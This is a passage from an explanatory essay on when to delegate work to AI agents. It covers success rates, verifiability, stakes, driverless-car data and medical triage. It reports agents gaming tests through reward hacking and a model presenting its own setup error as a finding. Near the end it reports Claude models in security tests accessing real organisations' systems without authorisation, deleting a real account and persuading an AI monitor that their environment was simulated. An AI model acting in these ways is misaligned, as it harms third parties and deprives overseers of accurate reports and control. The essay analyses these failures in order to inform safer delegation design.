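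A manager could not apply even an exact horizon directly to most jobs. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and success criteria that a program can check, while many jobs involve other people and results that no program can score. Agents did worse on METR's messier tasks, and their results dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests. METR's professionals also start each task without prior context. Someone who has worked on a project for years may finish in half an hour what takes them two hours, so a two-hour horizon can correspond to much less than two hours of that person's work.

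### What agents finish inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimated how often agents finished, without human intervention, the tasks that OpenAI's own researchers actually gave them. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

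These estimates come from working sessions, not a controlled test. An earlier report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), describes the method used in September. An AI classifier examined the sessions, judged whether the agent had succeeded, and estimated how long a person would have needed. OpenAI left out sessions whose outcome was uncertain. It updated the method for the November comparison, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed what they assigned to agents.

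That change could bias the trend either way. Researchers who learn what agents are bad at will stop giving them those tasks, and the success rate will rise even if the agents stay the same. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) raises this possibility. If researchers instead grow more confident and hand over harder work, the figures will understate the agents' progress. The doubling in seven months is so large that better agents probably explain much of it, but the figures can't show how much.

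The September report also shows how much a count of finished tasks can flatter an agent. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had involved at least one human intervention. Anyone who credited all these successes to the agents would have counted more than twice as many as the agents achieved alone. (The September and November figures cover different periods and use different methods, so combining them won't give a reliable overall success rate.)

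Horizons inside AI companies also look much shorter than those that forecasters extrapolate from benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the two at an 80% success rate. METR-style horizons estimated from a general benchmark score were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times longer than Google's. Some of the gap is expected, since METR's tasks are tidier than office work and its human times come from people with little context. But a factor of 33 is a good reason not to plan a project around an extrapolated horizon.

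### Whether the failure rate stays constant

If a task consists of repeated independent steps, an agent has the same chance of failing in each additional hour of work, measured by the time a human would need. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed this constant failure rate as the simplest explanation of METR's early results. The agent's success rate would then have a half-life. If an agent succeeds on half of one-hour tasks, it would succeed on a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks.

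In a rough test using OpenAI's figures, doubling the task length reduced success much less than the hypothesis of a constant failure rate predicts. Tasks in OpenAI's second band are twice as long as those in its first, so at a constant failure rate, completing one would be equivalent to completing two shorter tasks in a row. The success rate on the longer tasks should therefore be the square of the rate on the shorter ones. For October that gives 0.46 × 0.46, or about 21%, but agents achieved 35%. For March it gives about 5%, but agents achieved 13%.

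METR's data support the same conclusion. A constant failure rate would make the 80% horizon about a third of the 50% horizon, but Kwa and colleagues found it was a quarter to a sixth, so success falls more gradually with length than a half-life implies. Zhao recounts that Ord changed his mind in 2026 and concluded that agents' failure rates decline as a task goes on.

Zhao shows that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern as a failure rate that declines during each task. The pattern therefore doesn't show that an agent can mostly be left alone once it has got through the difficult beginning of a task. Suppose that half of the two-to-four-hour tasks suit an agent, which completes 83% of them, and that it completes only 9% of the other half. The average is 46%. If the tasks are twice as long and each group's failure rate stays constant, the agent completes 69% of the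 suitable tasks and about 1% of the unsuitable ones, and the average is 35%. These averages match OpenAI's October figures, although the agent's failure rate never declines during any task in the example.

Repeated attempts at the same task can help distinguish the two explanations. If a model had a 50% chance of success on every task of a given length, two attempts at a task would both succeed a quarter of the time. If it always succeeded at half the tasks and always failed at the other half, both attempts would succeed half the time. The evidence favours a mixture of easier and harder tasks. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of METR's tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Zhao also cites a finding by Nguyen and Fithian that in 83% of the sets of repeated attempts in METR's data, the attempts all succeeded or all failed,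 compared with about 60% if attempts had been independent.

Length may also make individual steps harder. In four experiments on two open reasoning models, Zhao used a task that a program could check step by step, and asked for either the original number of steps or twice as many. The models did worse on the same opening steps when the task was longer. The longer lists of data in the longer task seemed to cause the largest part of the effect. The task was artificial, but the result suggests that splitting a long assignment and giving an agent only the material it needs for each part could make the agent more accurate.

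If an agent's failures were mostly bad luck spread evenly over the work, a second attempt at a failed task would often succeed. If the work is instead a mixture of suitable and unsuitable tasks, a second attempt at an unsuitable one will probably fail too, and it is better to find out which tasks are unsuitable and give those to a person.

### Differences that length does not explain

In OpenAI's breakdown by kind of task, which covers August 1 to October 18, agents succeeded without intervention on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems. They did so on 25% of tasks that involved writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs a finished model and delivers its answers to users. Length may explain part of this gap. Complexity is also a likely cause, because serving code has to work with many other components, while monitoring a training run can often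 be done by looking for known signs of trouble.

Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, had agents work alone on whole freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do. They counted how often reviewers judged the agent's result at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Time horizons have grown rapidly since then, which suggests current agents would do much better.

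Whether AI succeeds also depends on the standard it is judged by. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, on work from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Doing an employee's work may require a different amount of context from matching a freelancer on a self-contained project, even when both take the same number of hours.

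*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) calls models "jagged" because they reach expert level on many hard tasks but fail at some that most people find simple.

An occasional error is tolerable when someone asks an AI one question, but an agent may have to make many easy judgments during a task. If it had to read 20 charts or screenshots, with an independent 97% chance of reading each one correctly, it would read them all correctly only 54% of the time. A task could therefore look suitable for an agent because every part is easy for a person, but the agent could still fail because it has so many chances to make an error.

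The time a task takes a person is still a sensible basis for a first guess at an agent's chances of success when nothing better is available, and complexity helps to explain why those chances fall as tasks get longer. But a few trial runs on the same kind of work will usually be more informative. A lab that knew only its agents' average success rate would supervise them too closely when they monitor training runs and not closely enough when they work on the serving code.

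## Whether the result can be checked

An agent that usually fails can still be worth using if its failures are easy to spot. If someone forgot the four-digit code to a safe, a machine could try codes unsupervised, even if it guessed wrong thousands of times, because the door stays shut after every wrong guess. An agent that recommends investments may be right far more often and still need supervision, because nobody can tell its good advice from its bad when it gives it.

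Verifiability is how easily and reliably someone can check a finished result. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) lists it among the properties that should determine how to delegate a task. Highly verifiable tasks, such as mathematical proofs, allow what the paper calls "trustless" delegation, where it doesn't matter who did the work. Open-ended research, which is harder to check, needs either a worker you trust or labor-intensive oversight.

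### What makes a result checkable

How easily a result can be checked depends on whether a correct answer exists, how long checking takes compared with doing the work, how soon the outcome is known, and whether a machine can do the checking. A task can be easy to check in some of these respects and hard in others.

| Result | Does a correct answer exist? | How long does a check take? | When does the outcome appear? | Can a machine check it? |
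|---|---|---|---|---|
| A formal proof | Yes | Usually far less time than finding the proof | At once | Yes, except for whether it proves the right statement |
| A deciphered letter | Yes, the text the sender wrote | Minutes, against hours or years of work | At once | Mostly: a program applies the key and a reader judges the sense |
| A program with tests | Yes, for whatever the tests cover | Seconds to hours | At once for the tests, later for other faults | Yes, for the tests |
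| A forecast that copper will cost more in a year | Yes | Seconds | After a year | Yes, after a year |
| A research direction | Often none that experts agree on | Possibly as long as the research itself | After years, if ever | No |

The copper forecast is easy to check, but only after the buyer has acted on it. One correct forecast is also weak evidence of skill, because guessing would be right about half the time. Someone who is right 60% of the time needs roughly 100 independent forecasts to show clearly that they do better than guessing. Research directions are harder to judge. When a project fails, the idea may have been bad or the team may have carried it out badly, and nobody learns what the rejected alternatives would have produced.

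Sometimes checking takes longer than the work. The Chinese blog post on AI training *凡是容易验证的事情,都会被AI做掉* (NOTA6, 2026) gives the example of an article that takes longer to fact-check than to write. Preparation can make checking easier, though. An answer key reduces marking a competition problem to a simple comparison, and a thorough set of tests makes a program similarly easy to check.

### Catching errors after the work

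According to *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024), an unreliable AI may be good enough when checking an answer is far easier than finding one. One of its examples is solving a differential equation. The methods can look like guesswork, but anyone can put a proposed solution back into the equation and see whether it holds. In the delegation model of Huang and colleagues, such a task takes little effort to check, and checking is likely to catch errors.

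A reliable check also makes repeated attempts worthwhile. If an agent has a 10% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, 22 attempts give it a 90% chance of solving it at least once. On average, about two of the 22 answers will be right, and without a check the user has no sure way to tell which. Real attempts are less independent than this, as METR's repeated runs showed, so the gain is smaller.

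OpenAI's mathematics release shows that a model can be valuable even with a low success rate. On October 6, 2026, the company published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven. That rate would be unacceptable in accounting, but in mathematics the failures do little harm, provided that someone or something can separate them from the successes.

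Historical ciphers are another good case. AFP's *'Mixed feelings'* (2026) reports that people using general-purpose AI models solved dozens of them that autumn. The engineer Carter Church used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said in October that people had cracked most of the list with AI since mid-September.

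You check such a solution by applying the proposed key to the whole letter. A wrong key may produce a word or two by luck, but not a page of coherent text. The check is weaker for very short messages, which may have several sensible readings. A language model applying the key might fill gaps with fluent invented text, so it is safer to use a simple program.

When a machine can check the work, an agent can run the check at each step as well as at the end. Errors then no longer compound over a long task, because the agent can redo a bad step as soon as it fails the check. Quanta Magazine's *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* (2026) describes mathematicians using proof checkers in a similar way. They break a problem into small pieces, solve these separately and reassemble them, confident that every piece is correct.

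### Training on results that can be scored

Being able to check results also affects how good models become. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task and receives a score, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This takes so many attempts that people can't score them all, so a fast automatic check is a great advantage.

In 2025 the AI researcher Jason Wei turned this observation into a general claim in *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier’s Law*. His "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training an AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He also predicted that AI will eventually solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. NOTA6 summarises his five conditions for a task to be easy to verify:

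- it has an objectively right answer
- a check takes seconds
- many checks can run at once
- the score closely follows the real quality of the work
- the score shows how good an answer is, so that training can rank several answers

Nobody has a scale for measuring verifiability, so the claim of proportionality can't be tested. The prediction about every solvable task has no date, so current failures can't refute it. It is easier to test the weaker claim that models improve faster on tasks that can be scored easily and accurately.

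Progress in mathematics fits this version well, as does progress in Slay the Spire, a strategy video game where every run ends in a clear win or loss. In six months, the best models went from struggling to beat the game to winning over 90% of runs at its base difficulty, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in Epoch AI's newsletter *The Epoch Brief*. But at the hardest difficulty, the best model won only 20% of runs, against an estimated 85% for top human players. Wins and losses are equally clear at both difficulties, so a clear result doesn't ensure that models will do well on a hard task.

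The ciphers are weaker support for Wei's claim about training than they seem, because the solvers used general-purpose models. Their success supports the claim only if skills that the models learned on other scored tasks carried over. Verifiability alone also can't easily explain differences between models. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch's mathematics index but scored 164 on the software one, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. Programs can score both kinds of work, so other factors must matter too, perhaps including what each company chooses to train on.

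Part of the pattern may come from which tasks researchers measure. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, point out that benchmarks often include only tasks that are easy to grade. Progress on other work is therefore easier to miss. Tasks with automatic checks also tend to have clear goals, which would help an agent even if it had never trained on them. Wei's claim is probably right as a tendency, but the evidence can't separate the effect of training from these other factors.

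A task can also be easy to score in training but hard to check in use. *rethinking verifiability* distinguishes problems that come with their own check, such as a coding task with tests, from problems that need privileged information to check, such as a competition question whose answer the grader already has. A model can train on thousands of old competition questions with known answers, but a user who asks it a new question has no answer key and may be unable to tell whether the model is right.

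### What a proof checker guarantees

A formal proof is a list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule. *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) traces this definition to the work of the mathematician David Hilbert about a century ago. A proof checker is a program that tests every step. The most popular one among mathematicians is Lean, in which people or AI systems write theorems and proofs as code.

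For most of its history, formal proof was too laborious for everyday use. Formalising the proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human labour (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its AI had formalised Fermat's Last Theorem, producing 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. Taylor (2026) writes in *Lean for the working mathematician* that any mathematician with a subscription to a frontier model can now check their own results in Lean. So the difficulty of checking a task's result can change quickly, even when the task stays the same.

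When Lean accepts a proof, the theorem as stated in Lean follows from the axioms. A reader can skip the argument, however long it is, but must still check that the Lean statement matches the question asked.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about formal mathematics, uses Fermat's Last Theorem to illustrate the difficulty. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. A short Lean version of it looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would therefore reject any proof of it. A mistake that turned a hard theorem into an easy one would be more dangerous, because an AI could then prove the easy version.

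An expert can spot the zero in seconds, but some statements rest on thousands of lines of definitions. The company Axiom used AI to formalise the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite groups. The definitions needed for its statement take up about 5,600 lines of code. Xena reports no encounter with anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups, and cites the existence of the proof as the strongest evidence that the statement is right. This argument is reasonable because a wrong definition would often make the statement false, and a false statement should have no proof.

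About 45% of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts came with some Lean code. Of the 290 theorems with code, about 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. For the manuscript on Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, the code Xena examined covers a corollary but not the main result. OpenAI never said the code covered everything. Xena saw no reason to expect the remaining comparisons to fail, but nobody had yet made them systematically.

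The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three had Lean code. Lean would have rejected a proof that depended on the wrong sign, but the withdrawals are weak evidence of how much Lean helped, because they came from a single error and more than half of all the released manuscripts had no Lean code.

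Proof checkers can themselves have bugs. Lean has had a soundness bug, which could let it accept a false proof. Someone also has to run the code, which can require a lot of memory. The Xena post reports that an attempt to compile Anthropic's 13 million lines ran out of memory, and that compilation succeeded only after Anthropic lent a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

Still, the work left for people can be much smaller than reading the proof. In November 2026, physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed the Lean version of its proof of a famous problem about Yang-Mills theory, which underlies particle physics. OpenAI had not yet released the 1,147-page written proof, according to Linford (2026) in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work*.

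Lean can't check whether a paper meets the field's other standards. In August, Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026) reported complaints that OpenAI had broken academic norms. OpenAI replied that it took responsibility for the correctness of its results and met the standards expected of human mathematicians.

### Work without an answer key

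In October 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own work for which no such checker exists, including designing graphics, writing short research articles and planning experiments. Each model had about as much context as a new employee and one attempt without human help. The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that Epoch would apply to an employee's work. They did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones.

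An automatic check would not have been enough to catch one of Astra's mistakes. Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their output length limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. The experiment ran to the end, and only someone who asked why so many answers were missing could notice the mistake.

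Hong's hand-graded November test included newer models. None passed, but two Claude models analysed a data center at a contractor's level. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 about 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. So models with similar benchmark scores can differ a lot on work that needs a human grader. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings.

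By October, Epoch had removed the task of making a basic chart from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. Epoch now partly automates this step in its daily work. No formal proof can establish that a chart is acceptable, but a person can tell at a glance whether it is.

Models have also struggled to judge research. For *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton of Anthropic gave models 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model matched experts' choices 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. Sarah Wang reran the test in November with newer models for her post *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026). They scored near or below the 50% expected from guessing, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored lowest.

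With only 92 pairs, luck can easily move a score by ten percentage points either way. The 60% is therefore barely distinguishable from guessing, and a score somewhat below 50% doesn't show that a model tends to choose bad research. The gap between 60% and the human estimate is harder to explain by luck. But if people match the experts' choices only 77% of the time, those choices are themselves debatable. TASTE measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong about which proposal would have worked.

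*IdeaTaste* (2026) uses a different standard, comparing over 90,000 AI-written proposals with what human research communities go on to publish. The AI proposals fell well short. Models could find the directions that a community was working on but were worse at turning them into concrete approaches. When experts reviewed proposals without knowing who wrote them, those with ideas found in no human paper did worst, which suggests that the models' poor results were not due to good ideas that everyone else had missed.

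Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. The gap is well supported. In the same autumn that AI produced hundreds of mathematical results, newer models did no better on TASTE, and METR found that judgment lagged behind coding. It is less certain that the gap is growing. If Epoch's October and November scores are comparable, the best average rose from 65% to about 82% in a month, so AI is also improving quickly at at least some open-ended work.

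### Passing the test without doing the task

An agent can pass a check without doing the task. For example, if you ask for a program that sorts lists and test it on three of them, it can pass every test by storing those three sorted lists, but it will fail on a fourth. Tomašev and colleagues call it reward hacking when a system exploits a loophole in its reward signal to score well in a way its designers did not intend. Reward hacking is also why METR's time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol was so uncertain.

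Reinforcement learning can make the problem worse, because it reinforces whatever scores well, including tricks. Wei's condition that the score should follow the real quality of the work may hold for early attempts but fail once a model has found a loophole. A test used for training therefore has to work on every kind of answer the model might find, and catching most ordinary mistakes may not be enough.

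Better checks partly solve this problem. A tester can generate fresh lists at random, hide them from the agent and confirm that the output contains the same items as the input. For some programs, the agent can also supply a formal proof that they meet their specification, which leaves people to check that the specification is right. These methods work less well for a research report. You can test whether its figures add up, but it is much harder to write a test for whether it focuses on the findings that matter.

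AI reviewers might check some of what tests miss. In *LLM verification*, Cunningham (2025) predicts that checking by language models will spread from proofs and code to all knowledge work. He imagines documents that come with a checklist, which several models fill in, of whether the factual claims are accurate, the argument is consistent, the central idea is new and the writing is readable.

Such reviewers may share the blind spots of the models they review, as Catalini and colleagues warn. They also seem weakest where other checks are missing. In Epoch's November test, models preferred their own output to better human work, and the TASTE results suggest that models are poor at judging which research to pursue. On Cunningham's checklist, a tick for accurate facts is probably more trustworthy than a tick for a new idea, because the reviewer can look the facts up.

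## How bad an error would be and whether it can be undone

Most people would let an unreliable AI system sort their holiday photographs but not order a demolition, even if it made mistakes equally often at both. The tasks differ in their stakes, meaning how much harm an error would do if nobody corrected it, and in their reversibility, meaning how far someone can undo an action's effects and how much effort or money that would take. Tomašev and colleagues treat these as separate properties of a task. In their scheme, drafting an email is reversible, but sending it is irreversible whether it contains a lunch invitation or a resignation, even though a resignation sent by mistake could do much more harm.

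| | Easy to undo | Hard or impossible to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Low stakes | Sorting holiday photographs into albums | Posting a birthday card |
| High stakes | Recording deaths in a pension register | Demolishing a house |

If a pension office records a living woman as dead, her payments stop and she may be unable to pay her rent. But the office can correct the entry and pay what it owes her. A misspelt name on a birthday card can't be corrected once the card is posted, but it does almost no harm.

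People often treat the severity of an error and its reversibility as one property. *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration* (Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz, 2025) describes low-risk tasks as having minimal negative outcomes and being easily reversible. The pension register and the birthday card each meet only one of these conditions.

An error is reversible in practice only if someone notices it in time. Suppose it does harm H if it stands, someone notices it in time with probability q, and putting it right costs u. Then

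expected loss from an error = (1 − q)·H + q·u

Suppose the wrong entry in the register does $10,000 of harm if it isn't caught in time and costs $200 to correct if it is. If 95% of the pensioners affected phone the office in time, the expected loss per error is $690. If only half do, it is $5,100. The office can also make the opposite mistake and keep paying someone who has died. That entry is just as easy to correct, but nobody phones to report it.

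### Speed and scale

Whether a person can help depends partly on how fast the task needs a response. A pension office can take a week over a doubtful case, while a car may have to brake within a second. Designers can sometimes gain time by giving a system a safe way to stop, as Bainbridge recommended for industrial plants. A car can usually pull over on a quiet street, but stopping in a freeway lane creates a new danger.

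An error can do more damage when it repeats across many cases. If clerks process 10,000 pension records, with an independent 1% chance of a mistake on each, they will get about 100 wrong. If a program has a 1% chance of containing a flaw that ruins every record, the average is also 100 wrong records, but the program will get either none or all 10,000 wrong.

The 10,000 errors are probably more than a hundred times as bad as 100 errors, because the office cannot answer 10,000 phone calls in a day. Repetition can make an error harder to undo. But it also makes the error easier to notice, and fixing the program once stops it from recurring.

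### Whether serious tasks need a person

A common argument for human involvement runs as follows:

- We must avoid serious errors.
- A person would catch the serious errors that an AI makes.
- So a serious task needs a person.

Afroogh and colleagues write that even where AI does better on average, people may help reduce rare but highly consequential errors.

The claim that a person would catch an AI's serious errors needs evidence for each kind of task. Afroogh and colleagues themselves cite research suggesting that faulty AI can mislead clinicians at every level of expertise, and a misled clinician will not catch the AI's error.

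High stakes alone are also not a reason to give a task to a person. As in the insurance example, deferring to a person reduces expected loss only if that person errs less than the AI. If the AI errs less, higher stakes strengthen the case for leaving the task to it.

### Driverless cars

Driving is a good test of the claim because an error can kill someone within seconds. Alphabet's Waymo runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat, and its riders can't be expected to catch the software's mistakes. If a rider took three seconds to look up, understand the danger and react, a car going 65 miles an hour would travel almost 290 feet in that time.

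The realistic alternative to a self-driving car is a human driver, who also makes mistakes. Waymo has compared its crashes with those of human drivers in the areas where it operates, with figures covering 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
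| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

Waymo has a stake in these results, so its method matters. Police never hear about roughly a third of human drivers' injury crashes, so Waymo raises the human figure to account for them. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. The airbag comparison has no such adjustment and still shows an 82% reduction.

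Serious crashes are rare enough that luck can noticeably affect the count. Waymo's cars had about three, while human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. Even if Waymo was lucky and its cars would average nine over that distance, that is still far fewer than 58.

The human figures include drunk, tired and distracted drivers. A sober, attentive driver would do better than this average, but nobody has the mileage data to calculate a crash rate for such drivers.

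Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports a similar result from an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. Over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers overall, but a higher rate in Austin.

On the city streets where Waymo operates, replacing the software with an ordinary human driver would probably cause more serious injuries than it prevented. A trained driver watching the software might catch some of its remaining errors, but would have to stay alert for thousands of uneventful miles, and people are bad at that kind of monitoring.

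### The freeway suspension

The comparison with human drivers doesn't cover freeways. On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Three of them had entered an active construction closure on Route 101, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026). The department also cited an incident involving highway patrol vehicles. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes a video of a Waymo car trying to get past officers who were holding back traffic.

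The department called the repeated incursions an imminent hazard to public safety. Similar incidents in May had already led to a restriction and corrective steps, but the problem came back. Waymo responded to the new order by pausing freeway rides in all its markets but kept its cars running on city streets.

A good average can hide a dangerous weakness in rare situations. Suppose the software causes an injury every time it meets a situation that arises once in ten million miles. That would add only 0.1 injury crashes per million miles and shrink Waymo's 82% reduction to 80%. Crash statistics also leave out cases where a car drives into a construction closure but hits nobody.

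The incidents somewhat support the idea that people catch rare errors, since most drivers understand what a line of cones and a police car mean. But human drivers also sometimes drive into construction zones, and the reports don't compare them with Waymo's cars, so the reports can't show that people are safer on freeways overall.

The regulators who acted on the errors were also not in the cars. They reviewed a series of incidents and withdrew permission for the cars to drive on one kind of road. When an error happens too fast for anyone to stop it, people can still decide where the system may operate. Because the cars share software, a weakness found in three of them is a reason to restrict the whole fleet.

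### Why AI's best role doesn't change steadily with risk

It would be simple if AI's role should shrink steadily as risk rises. Dai and Singh (2024), in *Using AI as Gatekeeper or Second Opinion*, describe a medical case in which it should not. Risk in their model means the probability that a patient has the disease. Stakes enter separately, as the cost of missing the disease relative to the cost of treating a healthy person. They compare three ways of organising a diagnosis:

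- The specialist examines every patient without AI.
- The AI screens every patient, and only those it flags see the specialist (AI as gatekeeper).
- The specialist examines every patient and then sees the AI's result (AI as second opinion).

The specialist makes the final decision on every patient they see, but is subject to anchoring, the tendency to stick too closely to the first opinion. If a specialist finds nothing and the AI then flags the disease, the specialist accepts the AI's result with probability

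min{1, p·(1 − α_S) / [(1 − p)·(1 − β_AI)]}

Here p is the probability that the patient is ill, 1 − α_S is the share of ill patients whom the specialist misses, and 1 − β_AI is the share of healthy patients whom the AI wrongly flags. So the specialist is more willing to believe the AI when the disease is likely, when specialists often miss it, and when the AI rarely raises false alarms.

In one of their examples, the AI detects 97% of ill patients but correctly clears only 62% of healthy ones. The specialist detects 77% and correctly clears 95%. A missed diagnosis costs 150 and an unnecessary treatment costs 50. Their formulas give the following expected costs per patient, with the lowest in each row in italics.

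| Probability of disease | Specialist alone | AI as gatekeeper | AI as second opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.7 | *4.7* | 5.5 |
| 33% | *13.1* | 13.2 | 13.5 |
| 60% | 21.7 | 23.2 | *11.5* |

When 10% of patients have the disease, the AI sends many healthy patients home before the specialist can treat them unnecessarily, and there are few ill patients for it to miss. When 60% have it, the main danger is that the specialist misses the disease. A second opinion from the AI then helps a lot, because the specialist accepts its correction 91% of the time.

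At 33%, neither arrangement works well. There are now enough ill patients that the cases the AI misses as gatekeeper do more harm than the unnecessary treatments it prevents would. As a second opinion, the AI changes the specialist's mind only 30% of the time when it flags a disease the specialist missed, and the specialist accepts its judgment whenever it wrongly clears an ill patient. A second opinion helps more as the share of ill patients rises, but at 33% the benefit is still too small.

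Dai and Singh say that the specialist should work alone between 31% and 35%, but their own cost formulas give an upper limit of about 37%. At 35%, a second opinion costs the same as screening, and both still cost more than the specialist alone.

This range is narrow, and it depends on the model's assumption that the specialist's time is free. At 33%, screening would spare the specialist 43% of the consultations, so it would be the cheapest option if a consultation cost even 1% as much as an unnecessary treatment. The result also depends on anchoring, because a specialist who weighed both opinions correctly could never do worse, on average, by getting an extra one for free.

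Dai and Singh find that some use of AI is always best if a missed diagnosis and an unnecessary treatment cost about the same. They ran a simulation with data on 210 patients, 47 of whom had glaucoma, and assumed that specialists detect only 60% of cases. When the two errors cost the same, using AI as a gatekeeper cut costs by about 25% to 45% compared with no AI. When a missed diagnosis cost three times as much as an unnecessary treatment, a highly sensitive AI did better as a second opinion than as a gatekeeper, and still cut costs by about 38% to 68%.

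Afroogh and colleagues apply the finding about intermediate patients to tasks of intermediate risk, where risk means how bad the consequences of an error are. Dai and Singh's model doesn't support that step. In the model, a patient with a 33% chance of a fatal disease is an intermediate case, even though an error could kill the patient.

### When an agent misjudges what it can undo

Requiring an agent to ask a person before any irreversible action works only if the agent can identify which actions are irreversible. This often depends on facts outside the task. Deleting a file is reversible if a backup exists. Deleting a customer's account is harmless in a simulation that the testers will reset, but may be permanent in a real company's database.

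In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models confused a test with the real world or overstepped their permission. The models were taking security tests, and their instructions said the exercise had no internet access. A configuration error let them reach the real internet, and they gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. One model deleted a user's account at a real company. Another justified a step it was about to take by describing it as harmless and reversible.

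The models had plenty of evidence that the systems were real. In the incident that worried Anthropic most, the model clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic then showed the same evidence, one piece at a time, to separate copies of the model, which classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in a way that favoured continuing its task.

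Anthropic also replayed parts of the incident with stronger hints that the systems were real. The model more often acknowledged that they might be real but went ahead about as frequently as before. When Anthropic added an explicit statement that the target was on the public internet, the model always gave up its original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

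The model that deleted the account made a different mistake. It recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. Clearer signs that the system was real did not change the model's behaviour, but signs that the model lacked permission made it much less likely to continue.

In these unusual tests, the models had instructions to attack a target, and Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. In a simulated version of the most serious incident, two newer models took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for the original model.

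The incidents still show a weakness in any rule that relies on the agent to judge whether an action can be undone. The agent may be most likely to misjudge this when the right answer would mean abandoning the task. A second AI that reads the agent's reasoning may not help. Anthropic tested such a monitor and found that it would have missed the most serious incident, because the agent's reasoning persuaded the monitor that the environment was simulated.

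### Making actions reversible by design

Building protection into the systems an agent uses is safer, because the protection then works even when the agent is wrong about its situation. It can make errors more likely to be noticed in time (raising q in the formula for expected loss), easier to undo (lowering u) or less harmful (lowering H).

Drafts let an agent prepare an action without carrying it out. When an agent can write emails but not send them, its mistakes reach customers only if a person sends them. This protection depends on that person checking the drafts, and someone who approves 200 a day may stop reading them.

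In staging, an agent makes large changes on a copy of a database or website, and a person or program compares the copy with the original before any change takes effect. An earlier version stays available in case an error appears later. The copy must have no connection to the real system, a condition that was not met in Anthropic's tests.

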